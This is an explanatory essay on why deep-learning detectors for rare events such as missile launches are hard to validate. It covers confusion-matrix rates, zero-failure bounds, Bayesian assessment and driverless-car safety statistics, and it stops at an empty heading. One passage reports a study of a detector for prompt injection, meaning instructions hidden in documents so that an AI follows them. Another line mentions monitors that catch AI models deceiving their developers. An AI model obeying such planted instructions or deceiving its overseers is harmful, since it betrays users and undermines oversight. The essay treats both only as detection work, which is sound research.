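# Why deep-learning detectors are hard to validate for rare events with little training data

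## What a rare-event detector does and what it means to validate one

A rare-event detector takes in sensor or other data and reports whether some infrequent event is present. Armed forces use such detectors to spot missile launches, schools buy them to spot guns, hospitals use them to find uncommon diseases, and AI companies build them to catch deliberate deception by their own models. Many of the newer ones rely on deep learning, in which a program learns to tell events from non-events by using examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Validating a detector means showing that it will work when the event occurs. For a spam filter, this involves counting errors on a few thousand real messages, but for a rare event there may be only a few hundred real cases, or a dozen, or none.

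### How missile warning works

Missile-warning satellites use infrared sensors to detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust in the first minutes of flight, and radars follow the missile after its motor has burned out (Anand, Arias and colleagues, *Preemptive Discussions*, 2021). The United States has six Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) satellites in geostationary orbit, and large radars at home, in Canada and in Britain. Together with smaller satellites in lower orbits, these can spot a launch anywhere within seconds, according to Reuters' *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024). The temperature and gases of the exhaust vary with the fuel and engine design, which helps to identify the missile.

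Software joins successive sensor readings into a track, which records the position, speed and brightness of one presumed object over time. A machine-learning detector scores each track by how closely it resembles a launch and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

Many other things are also hot or bright. The older Defense Support Program satellites, which the US Space Force retired in autumn 2026 after more than 50 years, also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The fullest public account of how operators deal with this is an instruction that US Strategic Command issued in 2011 and later released with redactions. It may be out of date. Hayes (2026) goes through it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Strategic Command divided the work into detection (telling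 a launch from aurora, solar glare or interference), discrimination (telling a threatening launch from a harmless one) and notification (passing the result to command centres). A planned American rocket launch therefore counts as an event for detection but not for discrimination, and good performance at one task doesn't show how well a system does the other.

Strategic Command also called the balance between doing these jobs and issuing false reports "adjustable", and said that false reports "can never be eliminated". It sets the balance differently for different users. Troops within range of a short-range missile have very little time, so their warning system is set to favor speed, even though this means more false reports. Warning of a nuclear attack on North America has to be nearly free of false reports, so operators look for confirmation from both infrared and radar.

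### How engineers train a deep network

A deep network is a long calculation, arranged in layers, with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer below, and the last layer produces a score *p* between 0 and 1. To train a network for missile warning, engineers would collect tracks and label each one as a launch or not a launch. They start with random parameters, run a labelled track through the network and compare the score with the label, using a formula that gives a bigger penalty for a worse score. A common choice is −ln(*p*) when the event is present and −ln(1−*p*) when it is absent. A real launch then gets a penalty of 0.11 if its score is 0.9, and 2.30 if its score is 0.1. The training program works out which small change to each parameter would lower the penalty, makes the changes, and repeats this with other tracks, often millions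 of times. No one writes down what a launch looks like. The engineers then run the network on tracks that were not used in training. SIPRI (2024), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the same process and specifies that it needs extensive data sets, which the builder of a rare-event detector lacks.

Data from missile-warning satellites are mostly secret, but there is published work on a similar problem. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) presents a deep network, small enough to run on a satellite, that looks for fires in mid-wave infrared images. Burning pixels are a tiny minority in these images. The researchers first trained the network to reconstruct hidden parts of images, which requires no labels, and then trained it on labelled fires. A forest fire is the event for this network but a nuisance for a missile detector, even though the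 physical signal is much the same, so the event has to be defined before anything is counted.

### The counts and the rates

An input is a positive if the event is present and a negative if it is absent. In missile warning, negatives far outnumber positives. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). That makes about 78,000 tracks a year, of which about 65 are real. In a trial on more than 100,000 recorded tracks, a machine-learning filter removed 80 per cent of the false ones and no real ones. The table below applies that 80 per cent to a year of tracks. It also assumes one missed event, although the trial had none, so that no cell is zero.

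| | Real event (positive) | No event (negative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alarm | 64 | 15,587 | 15,651 |
| Detector stays below the threshold | 1 | 62,348 | 62,349 |
| Total | 65 | 77,935 | 78,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these cells:

- The base rate is how often the event occurs among all inputs: 65 of 78,000, or 0.08 per cent.
- The miss rate is the share of real events that the detector fails to report: 1 of 65, or 1.5 per cent. Recall is one minus the miss rate, here 98.5 per cent.
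- The false alarm rate is the share of event-free inputs on which the detector reports an event: 15,587 of 77,935, or 20 per cent.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real events: 64 of 15,651, or 0.4 per cent.

Changing the threshold moves tracks between the two upper rows but never between the columns. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and, eventually, more misses. Accuracy is almost useless here because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9 per cent of these tracks correctly. Strategic Command's instruction treats a miss as more serious than a false alarm. Hayes reports that operators who send out a false report have to cancel it at once, whereas a missed missile event "constitutes mission failure".

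The table depends on public figures that do not agree well. Hayes, citing an online video, says that Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado sees between six and 20 missiles in a quiet shift. Even at six missiles a shift and one shift a day, that is 180 a month, whereas the figures from Sodders imply about five. Perhaps the two sources count different sensors, or mean different things by a real event. If 180 of the 6,500 monthly tracks were real launches, the same filter, with the same miss and false alarm rates, would have a precision of about 12 per cent instead of 0.4 per cent.

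Sodders also does not state how many of the 100,000 tracks in the trial were real launches. The operational ratio would give about 83, but the testers may well have added more. The result "no real event lost" is strong evidence if the filter kept thousands of launches, but much weaker evidence if it kept 83.

### Validation, verification and training

Validating a detector means gathering evidence that it will perform well enough in real use. Machine-learning engineers use the word differently when they speak of a "validation set", which is a set of examples that they hold back during training and use to choose settings such as the size of the network. Choosing these settings is part of building the detector. Good results on those examples are weak evidence about real use, because the engineers picked the settings that did well on them.

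Verification, unlike validation, means checking that a system meets its written specification. For example, in *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a solicitation with a September 2026 deadline, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology, wants AI software that combines video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports into a picture of missile and space threats. The software must produce results within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably two, and handle bursts of about five gigabytes a minute. An engineer can verify both requirements on a test bench in an afternoon, using recorded or even meaningless data, without needing a missile.

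It takes validation, not a speed test, to show whether the software would recognise an attack. DIU requires bidders to hand over documentation from which the government can evaluate the models and the training and test data. But it lists the ability to validate performance against "representative operational test cases" as a feature that would set a bid apart, not as a requirement. Calling test cases representative also assumes that someone knows what the operational cases will look like. That assumption is fair for a busy system, where last month's cases are a decent guide to next month's, but doubtful for an event that has never happened.

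A detector can pass verification and still fail in use if its specification omits the case that matters. Strategic Command seems to judge its own warning system mostly by what is easy to check. The ten official measures of effectiveness are blacked out in the released text, but Hayes describes them as relating to such things as message delays, the time a second sensor needs to confirm a detection, and the warning time left before impact. All are worth measuring, but most can be measured only on events that somebody has already detected.

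### Rare, scarce and impossible to try

Validation is hard when the event is rare, when few examples of it exist, or when nobody can stage it in reality. People often confuse these conditions, but each can occur without the others and calls for a different remedy.

A rare event makes up a small share of a detector's inputs, but it is scarce only if few examples are on file. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder for which hospitals screen newborns, affects about one American baby in 10,000 to 15,000, which makes it rarer than a real launch among the tracks in the table above. But with well over three million births a year, the country adds a few hundred cases annually, and decades of screening have left thousands on file. Somebody validating a detector for it has enough positives, though they need access to the records and patience with false alarms. Examples can also be scarce for reasons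 other than rarity. In January 2020 hardly any hospital had chest scans of patients with COVID-19 because the disease was new, but within months it was common.

Rarity does not determine whether a detector can be tested in a trial, where testers cause the event deliberately. Car crashes are rare per kilometre driven, but engineers can stage them with dummies in the seats as often as the budget allows. Heart attacks are common, but no doctor may cause one to see whether a monitor detects it. This hardly matters, because the monitor can be tested on the many heart attacks already recorded in hospital archives.

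That leaves the scarcity of real examples and the impossibility of a trial. A given school will almost certainly have no footage of a real gunman in its corridors, but it can ask an actor to walk past the cameras with a replica. The staged footage differs from the real thing in ways that may matter, but it does contain a gun-shaped object. By contrast, when a foreign army fields a new missile, the warning crews may have one or two observed test flights and no way to order another.

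A detector that only has to tell whether something has been launched can be tested on real positives, and there are more of them each month. In January 2020, the SBIRS satellites detected over a dozen Iranian missiles fired at American personnel in Iraq, according to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*. Strategic Command's instruction, as Hayes quotes it, also has a category for planned domestic and cooperative launches that the sensors will probably detect. Each of these launches is in effect a test of the sensors with a known answer.

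Anand and colleagues point out that no operational data on a nuclear attack exist, so anyone training a deep network to recognise one would have to construct the examples artificially. There is also no trial attack to test the network on. The real record consists entirely of negatives, including the false alarms of 1960 and 1983. Single launches, test flights and regional wars provide evidence about parts of the problem, such as whether a sensor can detect a plume, but much less about hundreds of missiles launched at once by an adversary who is trying to blind the sensors. How far the evidence about the parts applies to the whole is a matter of judgment, even with data from more test launches.

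### What is known about machine learning in missile warning

According to SIPRI, warning systems have long used rule-based programs, which apply developers' rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. These programs are predictable and can be inspected, but people have to keep updating the rules. As recently as November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) described American early warning as semi-automated, with people interpreting the data.

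The best-documented step towards machine learning is the filter from the table of counts, which Northrop Grumman developed and called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. It began as the winning entry in a staff competition at Space Systems Command, the Space Force's purchasing arm, and had a budget of $5.4 million. Its algorithms examine dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude. C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, reported in January 2024 that the company trains the filter on real-world data and has to add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios as they appear. Neither account establishes that the filter is a deep network, and a program that weighs a few dozen chosen features could just as well use a simpler kind of machine learning.

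The two accounts also leave unclear what happens to a track that the filter rates as false. Sodders writes of reducing the number of false events that operators see, which suggests that the filter removes tracks from the screen. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET that the software would mark a doubtful track but still show it to the operator, who would decide. The difference matters for validation because an operator has a chance to catch the software's mistakes if it only marks tracks, but would never see a real launch that it wrongly removed.

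Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the software was due to enter service in 2025. It is unclear whether it did. Agahi, writing in late 2026, mentions only the development work of 2024. The Space Force accepted new missile-warning software in September 2025 as part of the FORGE programme, but in its announcement Space Operations Command promised more speed, accuracy and automation and did not mention machine learning.

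DIU's solicitation is more ambitious than the Northrop filter. It covers detection, classification and attribution to a particular actor, and asks for alerts with confidence scores that human analysts or automated workflows can use. Because it is a request for prototypes, it shows what the Pentagon wants to buy rather than what it has. Contractors are pursuing similar work. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that Northrop Grumman and BAE have each joined with an AI firm to work on missile defence.

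Most of the information needed to judge these systems is secret. SIPRI describes public information about plans for AI in the nuclear domain as severely limited for every nuclear-armed state. No miss rate is public for any missile-warning detector now in service, and Hayes found no current public figure for how many events the American system detects and dismisses each day. Outsiders cannot tell whether a deep network is already used anywhere between the satellite and the president. We can therefore use missile warning to reason about what validation could show, but we can learn little from it about what its operators have shown.

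## What a test can show when there are few or no real events

Only real events provide evidence of how often a detector misses them. The false tracks in the trial of Northrop Grumman's filter show how well it recognises false tracks, but a million more would not make its miss rate any less uncertain.

### The bound for a test without misses

Suppose testers play recordings of *n* real launches to a detector and it reports every one. If its true miss rate is *m* and the launches are independent of each other, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)^*n*. With 30 launches and a miss rate of 50 per cent, the chance is about one in a billion, so a clean result all but rules out a detector that bad. With a miss rate of 5 per cent the chance is 21 per cent, and a clean result would be no great surprise. Somewhere in between is the miss rate at which the chance of a clean result is exactly 5 per cent.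 This is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound, the worst miss rate still compatible with the test at that level:

(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Real events in the test, all detected | 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate | Shortcut 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
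| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Cutting the bound to a tenth of its value takes about ten times as many events. Getting it below 1 per cent takes 299 events, all of them detected. Collecting those would take more than four and a half years at about 65 real missile events a year, a rate based on Sodders's figures.

The 95 per cent describes the test procedure. A detector with a miss rate above the bound would have less than a 1-in-20 chance of completing the test without a miss. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that this particular detector's miss rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor has to state how plausible the various miss rates were before the test, which is harder and is discussed below.

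If the Northrop trial contained only 83 real launches, the upper bound on the filter's miss rate is 3.5 per cent. With 65 real events a year, the filter could then miss two or three of them annually. If the trial contained 3,000 real launches, the bound is 0.1 per cent, or about one missed launch in 15 years.

With no real events, the upper bound on the miss rate is 100 per cent, because there are no results to rule out any rate. Anyone who wants to measure how well a detector recognises real nuclear attacks faces this problem.

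### When the detector misses some events

Once a detector has missed something, testers usually report an interval with a lower and an upper end. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) gives a small example, using a language model to detect prompt injection, which means instructions that an attacker hides in a document so that an AI system will follow them. The model reads a user's question together with a document retrieved to answer it, and labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious. Only six of the 659 test pairs were truly suspicious, and the model labeled one of those six suspicious.

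The observed recall for this class is therefore one in six, or 17 per cent. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval contains every possible true recall *r* except those that make this result too unlikely. At the lower end, the chance of one or more detections in six is only 2.5 per cent, so 1 − (1 − *r*)^6 = 0.025 and *r* = 0.4 per cent. At the upper end, the chance of one or none is 2.5 per cent, so (1 − *r*)^6 + 6*r*(1 − *r*)^5 = 0.025 and *r* = 64 per cent. The test is thus compatible with a detector that recognises anywhere from almost none to nearly two thirds of suspicious pairs.

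Rai instead reports the Wilson interval, which runs from 3.0 to 56.4 per cent. It contains every *r* for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of *r*. It is shorter than the exact interval because it is designed to contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time on average, and for some true values it does so less often. Whatever the true value is, the exact interval contains it at least 95 per cent of the time, which makes it the safer choice when an error could lead to deaths. Rai considers the estimate too noisy to trust under either method.

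The number of misses also depends on how the testers define a miss. The detector labelled four of the five missed pairs malicious, so a user would still have received a warning. If any warning counts as a detection, the detector caught five of the six pairs, and the exact interval for its recall runs from 36 to 99.6 per cent.

Testers should plan for misses. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence takes 299 events if the detector misses none and 473 if it misses one. Testers who plan for 299 events and see one miss therefore need at least 174 more, which they may not have.

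### What the bound assumes

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a test that came close to meeting all the assumptions behind the bound. An electricity company wanted to show that the software protecting a nuclear reactor would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands (situations in which the reactor has to shut down). Showing this with 99 per cent confidence takes 4,603 demands in a row without a failure. Everyone involved agreed that the company's simulator was representative of real operation and that they could tell in every case whether the software had responded correctly. Real demands are far apart in time, so they are largely independent of each other, and the software would stay the same unless it failed.

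Detectors of rare events seldom meet all these conditions. For example, the events may not be independent. If a detector detects all 12 missiles that one army fires from one region in one night, the formula gives a bound of 22 per cent. But the missiles have similar engines and the satellites observe them through the same weather, so if one is visible, the others probably are too. In the extreme case, where the detector would either detect all 12 or miss all 12, they count as a single event and the bound is 95 per cent. Most real cases lie in between. For 300 launches in 30 salvos of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each salvo, a standard correction from survey statistics divides the 300 by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. That leaves the equivalent of about 55 independent launches and a bound of about 5 per cent instead of 1.

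The test events also have to come in the same mix as future events. Suppose that 270 of 300 test launches are large space rockets, which are easy to see, and 30 are small missiles. If the detector misses none, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1 per cent overall but 9.5 per cent for small missiles, because only 30 of them were in the test. If a future enemy launches only small missiles, the 9.5 per cent bound is the relevant one. The test gives no bound below 100 per cent for a type of missile it did not include.

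Rai's detector shows how large the difference can be. It caught 309 of 311 attacks from the same generator that produced its training data, with a Wilson interval for recall from 97.7 to 99.8 per cent. On PoisonedRAG, a public collection of 300 attacks from other researchers, it caught two, whereas the same model without the special training caught 14.3 per cent. Rai argues that these attacks are outside the detector's scope, since it was built to find hidden instructions and the passages in PoisonedRAG contain only false facts. That is a fair defence of the design, but an operator who faces both kinds of attack can't use 97.7 per cent as a lower bound on recall, however many pairs it is based on.

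Wrong labels can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose that 300 missiles are launched, a detector misses 15, and the archive contains only the launches that the detector reported. A tester who replays the archive will find 285 detections in 285 launches and calculate an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the miss rate, although the true rate is 5 per cent. In other systems, the detector's own action removes the evidence needed to label a case. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that makes a self-driving car brake when it detects danger. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. To label the case, analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, so the label's accuracy depends on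 the simulation's.

Finally, the bound applies only to the version of the detector that was tested. Littlewood and Wright asked what should happen if the reactor software failed during its 4,603 demands and the engineers fixed the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This gives no credit for earlier successes, but it also ignores the earlier failure. Software with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each demand passes a test of 4,603 demands about once in 100 attempts, so a company that keeps retesting will eventually pass, even if its repairs do nothing.

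Their alternative starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then updates on all the successes and failures together. A failure on the first demand raises the next requirement to 6,634 demands without failure. The requirement is 5,635 after a failure on the 1,000th demand and 2,033 after a failure on the 4,602nd, the last demand of the test in this version of the calculation. Littlewood and Wright assume that a repair doesn't introduce a new fault. That may be reasonable when a programmer corrects one line, but it is much less so for a deep network, because retraining on a missed event can change every parameter and so change the response to events that the old version detected. Each time Northrop Grumman adds a new foreign weapon to its filter's training scenarios, the old trial becomes weaker evidence about the filter in use.

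### Testing for very low failure rates

A miss rate of 1 per cent may be acceptable in a detector backed up by other sensors, but some systems must be so much more reliable that testing them enough is impractical. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, worked this out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for software such as aircraft controls. Engineers commonly require such software to have a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, which means it fails on average once in ten billion hours. That is about 1.1 million years of running one copy, or 114 years of running 10,000 copies at once. Testers would need to see at least one failure to estimate the rate, and a single failure would give only a poor estimate.

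The calculation uses only the number of failures and the running time. Reliability-growth modelling is an attempt to learn more from the same testing. Programmers run the software until it fails, record how long that took, fix the bug, and repeat. As they remove bugs, failures become rarer, and the modeller extends this trend to predict the failure rate of the latest version without testing it at length.

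Butler and Finelli extrapolated failure rates from published data on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to 0.08 per cent after the sixth, roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The target, for a system that handles ten inputs a second, was 2.8 × 10^−15 per input. If the line continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections. But the programmers would first have to find the 23rd bug, which would cause a failure about once in 10^14 inputs. At ten inputs a second, that would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Extrapolation therefore does not shorten testing in practice, even on the generous assumption that the trend holds for thousands of years beyond the data.

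The exception is a system that receives inputs slowly, because the calculation depends on how many inputs the system handles in service. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Butler and Finelli set such slow systems aside because they were interested in real-time control. A rare-event detector resembles them in that it may meet a real event only once in months or years, but the 16 days of testing would have to include about 14 million different, realistic events. Recordings could not provide that many, though an engineer with a trusted simulator perhaps could.

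In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how much a period without accidents should change an assessor's estimate of the probability of future accidents. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) explains that the hours an airliner flies before certification add almost no support for a claimed accident probability of one in a billion per hour. Practically all the confidence has to come from other evidence, which Littlewood and Strigini thought was too weak to support such a claim.

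Similar reasoning applies to a detector with a modest target. If an assessor starts by treating every miss rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and the detector then detects all *n* events, the chance that it will also detect the next *k* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1). On this evidence alone, a detector that has caught all 30 launches in three years has a 97 per cent chance of detecting the next launch, but only a 51 per cent chance of detecting all 30 in the next three years.

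### What driverless fleets had shown by 2026

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to measure a rare failure by counting. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The bound for a test without failures is the same as for detectors, with miles in place of events, so ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

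A test without deaths would show only that the death rate is probably no worse than the human one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate within 20 per cent would take about (1.96/0.2)^2 = 96 deaths. At the human rate, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is probably no worse than the human one. They concluded that test driving alone can't establish the safety of self-driving cars before their release.

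The software engineer Derek Jones, whom Strigini quotes, called the 400 years "just silly" and asked why there should be only 100 cars. A hundred thousand cars, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify letting the cars onto the road, which somebody has to decide before a fleet of 100,000 can exist. After airliners have been flying for years, regulators can see from accident statistics that most types are safe, but at certification they need a way to tell whether a new type will be one of the unsafe ones.

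Ten years after the RAND report, Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers in several American cities, had nearly reached the report's first figure of 275 million miles. They had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) had reported 220 million at the end of March, so at that pace the fleet passed 275 million in July and would reach 8.8 billion in about 42 years.

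The record is very good for common kinds of crash. The company compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for the roads they drive on. It counts 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 per cent fewer with serious injury or death. Its cars had about three crashes of the more serious kind, where human drivers would have had about 58. Although three is a small count, the exact interval around it, from 0.6 to 8.8, is far below 58. An independent study of about 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

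Waymo called the data "unequivocal" in September 2026. That seems right for injuries, but the data are less clear about deaths. The category of serious crashes combines deaths with severe injuries, so any number of the three crashes, from none to all, could have been fatal. Human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have caused about three deaths over the same 271 million miles. If none of the three crashes was fatal, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate is 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. If all three were fatal, with one death each, the bound is 2.9. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles is only just enough for the zero-failure test to begin to show anything about the death rate. The large drop in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths as well, but that is an inference from a different kind of event.

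A count of zero crashes can mislead when few were expected. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and an equally safe fleet would have had a 15 per cent chance of having none. Waymo also had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, where ten were expected, so the zero there is strong evidence of a reduction.

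The assumptions behind the bound hold only roughly for this record. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the miles are weaker evidence about other roads. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles in the latest California data. Nobody inside an empty car can be hurt, so empty miles lower the injury rate without any better driving. Waymo also accumulated the 271 million miles as its software and vehicles changed. In July 2026, it was starting to test a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist on board.

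Even with these reservations, driverless cars are far easier to validate than most detectors of rare events. Every mile driven tests the system, minor crashes give early warning of major ones, and the company learns of a crash soon after it happens. A missile-warning system, by contrast, can operate for 50 years without a real attack to detect.

### Starting from what the assessor already knows

The main objection to these calculations is that they ignore everything the assessor knows except the number of miles or events in the test. Strigini makes this point while defending the RAND conclusion. Carmakers take precautions, which are a reason for some confidence before the first test drive. Yet the classical bound is almost identical to the result of a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. For a car, that assumption implies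 a 50 per cent chance that it kills someone on more than half of all miles driven, which nobody believes. The assumption is less absurd for a new detector and an unfamiliar event, where it implies a 50 per cent chance that the detector misses the event more than half the time.

An assessor who wants to use prior knowledge normally has to supply a full probability distribution over all failure rates. Few people can justify one, and when failures are absent or very rare, the result can depend largely on which one they choose. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, a method developed at City, University of London, that requires much less information. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a lower limit on the failure rate of any real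 system. The method finds the least favourable answer that any distribution fitting these statements can give, so the result holds for all of them.

When the test has no failures, the least favourable distribution has only two points. It puts the probability θ exactly on the goal, and the rest just above the failure rate *p* that the assessor wants to rule out. After *n* miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below *p* is

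θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

Zhao and colleagues apply this method to the RAND problem. The assessor wants 95 per cent confidence that a car is at least as safe as a human driver, and is already 90 per cent confident that it is 100 times safer. That prior confidence is equivalent to odds of 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1. Each million miles without a death raises the odds by about 1.1 per cent, so the car must drive 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the prior confidence is only 10 per cent, it must drive 476 million. At a prior confidence of about 50 per cent, the distance is the same as RAND's.

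The result in the first case depends mostly on the prior confidence of 90 per cent. If it were 95 per cent, the car would need no test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor could base this confidence on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved as good as their developers had believed. They put most weight on a simple backup, such as a program that brings the car to a safe stop without using machine learning, because engineers can verify it by established methods. Failure-free testing, however long, cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the system is better than that goal.

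The same formula applies to a detector. Suppose an assessor wants 95 per cent confidence that a missile detector has a miss rate of at most 5 per cent, and has some prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 per cent. Each detected launch multiplies the odds by at least 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042.

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 1% | Launches needed, all detected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 125 |
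| 50% | 72 |
| 90% | 19 |
| 95% | 0 |

The classical bound requires 59 launches regardless of the assessor's prior confidence. An assessor who can justify prior confidence of 90 per cent needs only a third as many, which matters when launches are scarce. But it is hard to see how anyone could justify that confidence for a deep network, because the miss rates of earlier missile detectors are not public and a network lacks the simple logic that makes a backup program easy to verify. For a nuclear attack, there are no real events to test on, so the assessor's confidence remains what it was at the start.

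The same framework covers retraining. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven its 69 million miles and then gets new software or moves to another city. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no less safe, all the old miles count and no more are needed. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, the new version has to drive another 19 million miles without a death. At 80 per cent, it has to drive about 170 million, far more than the original did, because the assessor had a strong argument that the first version met its goal but has only a weak comparison for the second. A developer who retrains a detector every few months would have to make such a comparison each time.

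A single failure raises the number of launches needed even more. Suppose the assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence also maintains that no detector can have a miss rate below 0.1 per cent. If a missile detector then misses one launch during the test, the requirement rises from 19 launches to 94, including the one missed. Without that lower limit on the miss rate, no number of launches would be enough, because the prior confidence could consist entirely of a belief that the detector never misses, which one miss refutes.

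Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor can end up more confident in a monitor when the test log is less detailed. Their monitor can fail by missing a danger or by braking without need. As long as it doesn't fail, the number of tests needed is the same however detailed the log is. The difference appears if the monitor fails once and the assessor has set a lower limit only for the total failure rate. If the log records only that a failure occurred, a finite number of further successes restores the lost confidence. If it records that the failure was a miss, no number of successes can, because a good monitor might fail only by braking without need, and the miss rules out such a monitor. To regain confidence, the assessor with the more detailed log needs evidence for a separate lower limit on the rate of misses.

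A low total failure rate can also hide a high miss rate. Salako and Muhammad give an invented log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses, a total failure rate of 0.008 per cent. If the car was in real danger on only 20 of those occasions, the monitor missed one danger in ten.

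## False alarms, base rates and where to set the threshold

Testers can count a detector's false alarms without any real events, using inputs in which nothing happened, which are usually plentiful. They can bound the false alarm rate the same way as the miss rate, with event-free inputs in place of launches. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculates this bound for cameras that look for defects in factory products. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 0.1 per cent takes at least 2,995 images of defect-free products. A missile-warning centre with 6,500 tracks a month would collect that many tracks in two weeks.

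### One decision a second

Take an imaginary detector that decides once a second whether a nuclear attack has begun. It makes about 31.6 million decisions a year, so a false alarm rate of one in a million produces about 32 false alarms a year. Suppose that an attack comes once in 50 years and that the detector never misses one. Over those 50 years it raises 1,578 false alarms and one real one, so about 1 alarm in 1,600 is real. In general,

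precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate. If an attack counts as one positive second, the base rate is one second in 50 years, or 6.3 × 10^−10. For half of all alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to be about the same, roughly 6 in 10 billion.

A tester can demonstrate a false-alarm rate of one in a million with 35 days of event-free recordings, provided that the detector raises no false alarm on them. Demonstrating a rate of 6 in 10 billion takes 150 years of recordings, and there are not enough of them even when they don't need to contain events.

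These calculations treat each second as independent of the last, which is wrong for a real sensor. Sunlight glinting off a cloud looks much the same from one second to the next, so a detector that mistakes it for a launch will probably keep doing so until the glint ends. If a typical glint lasts 30 seconds, the 32 false alarms in a year come from about one glint, which an operator would count as one false alarm. About 1 alarm in 50 is then real, instead of 1 in 1,600. Half of all alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of about 2 in 100 million per second, 30 times higher than the rate calculated before.

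Clustering of false alarms weakens the evidence from a test, as it does for missiles launched in salvos, because 35 days contain far fewer different conditions of light and cloud than seconds. It also means that requiring two alarms in a row removes almost no false alarms, since a glint lasts 30 seconds. If errors were independent, the same rule would cut false alarms to one in about 32,000 years.

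### Why a poor detector can have excellent scores

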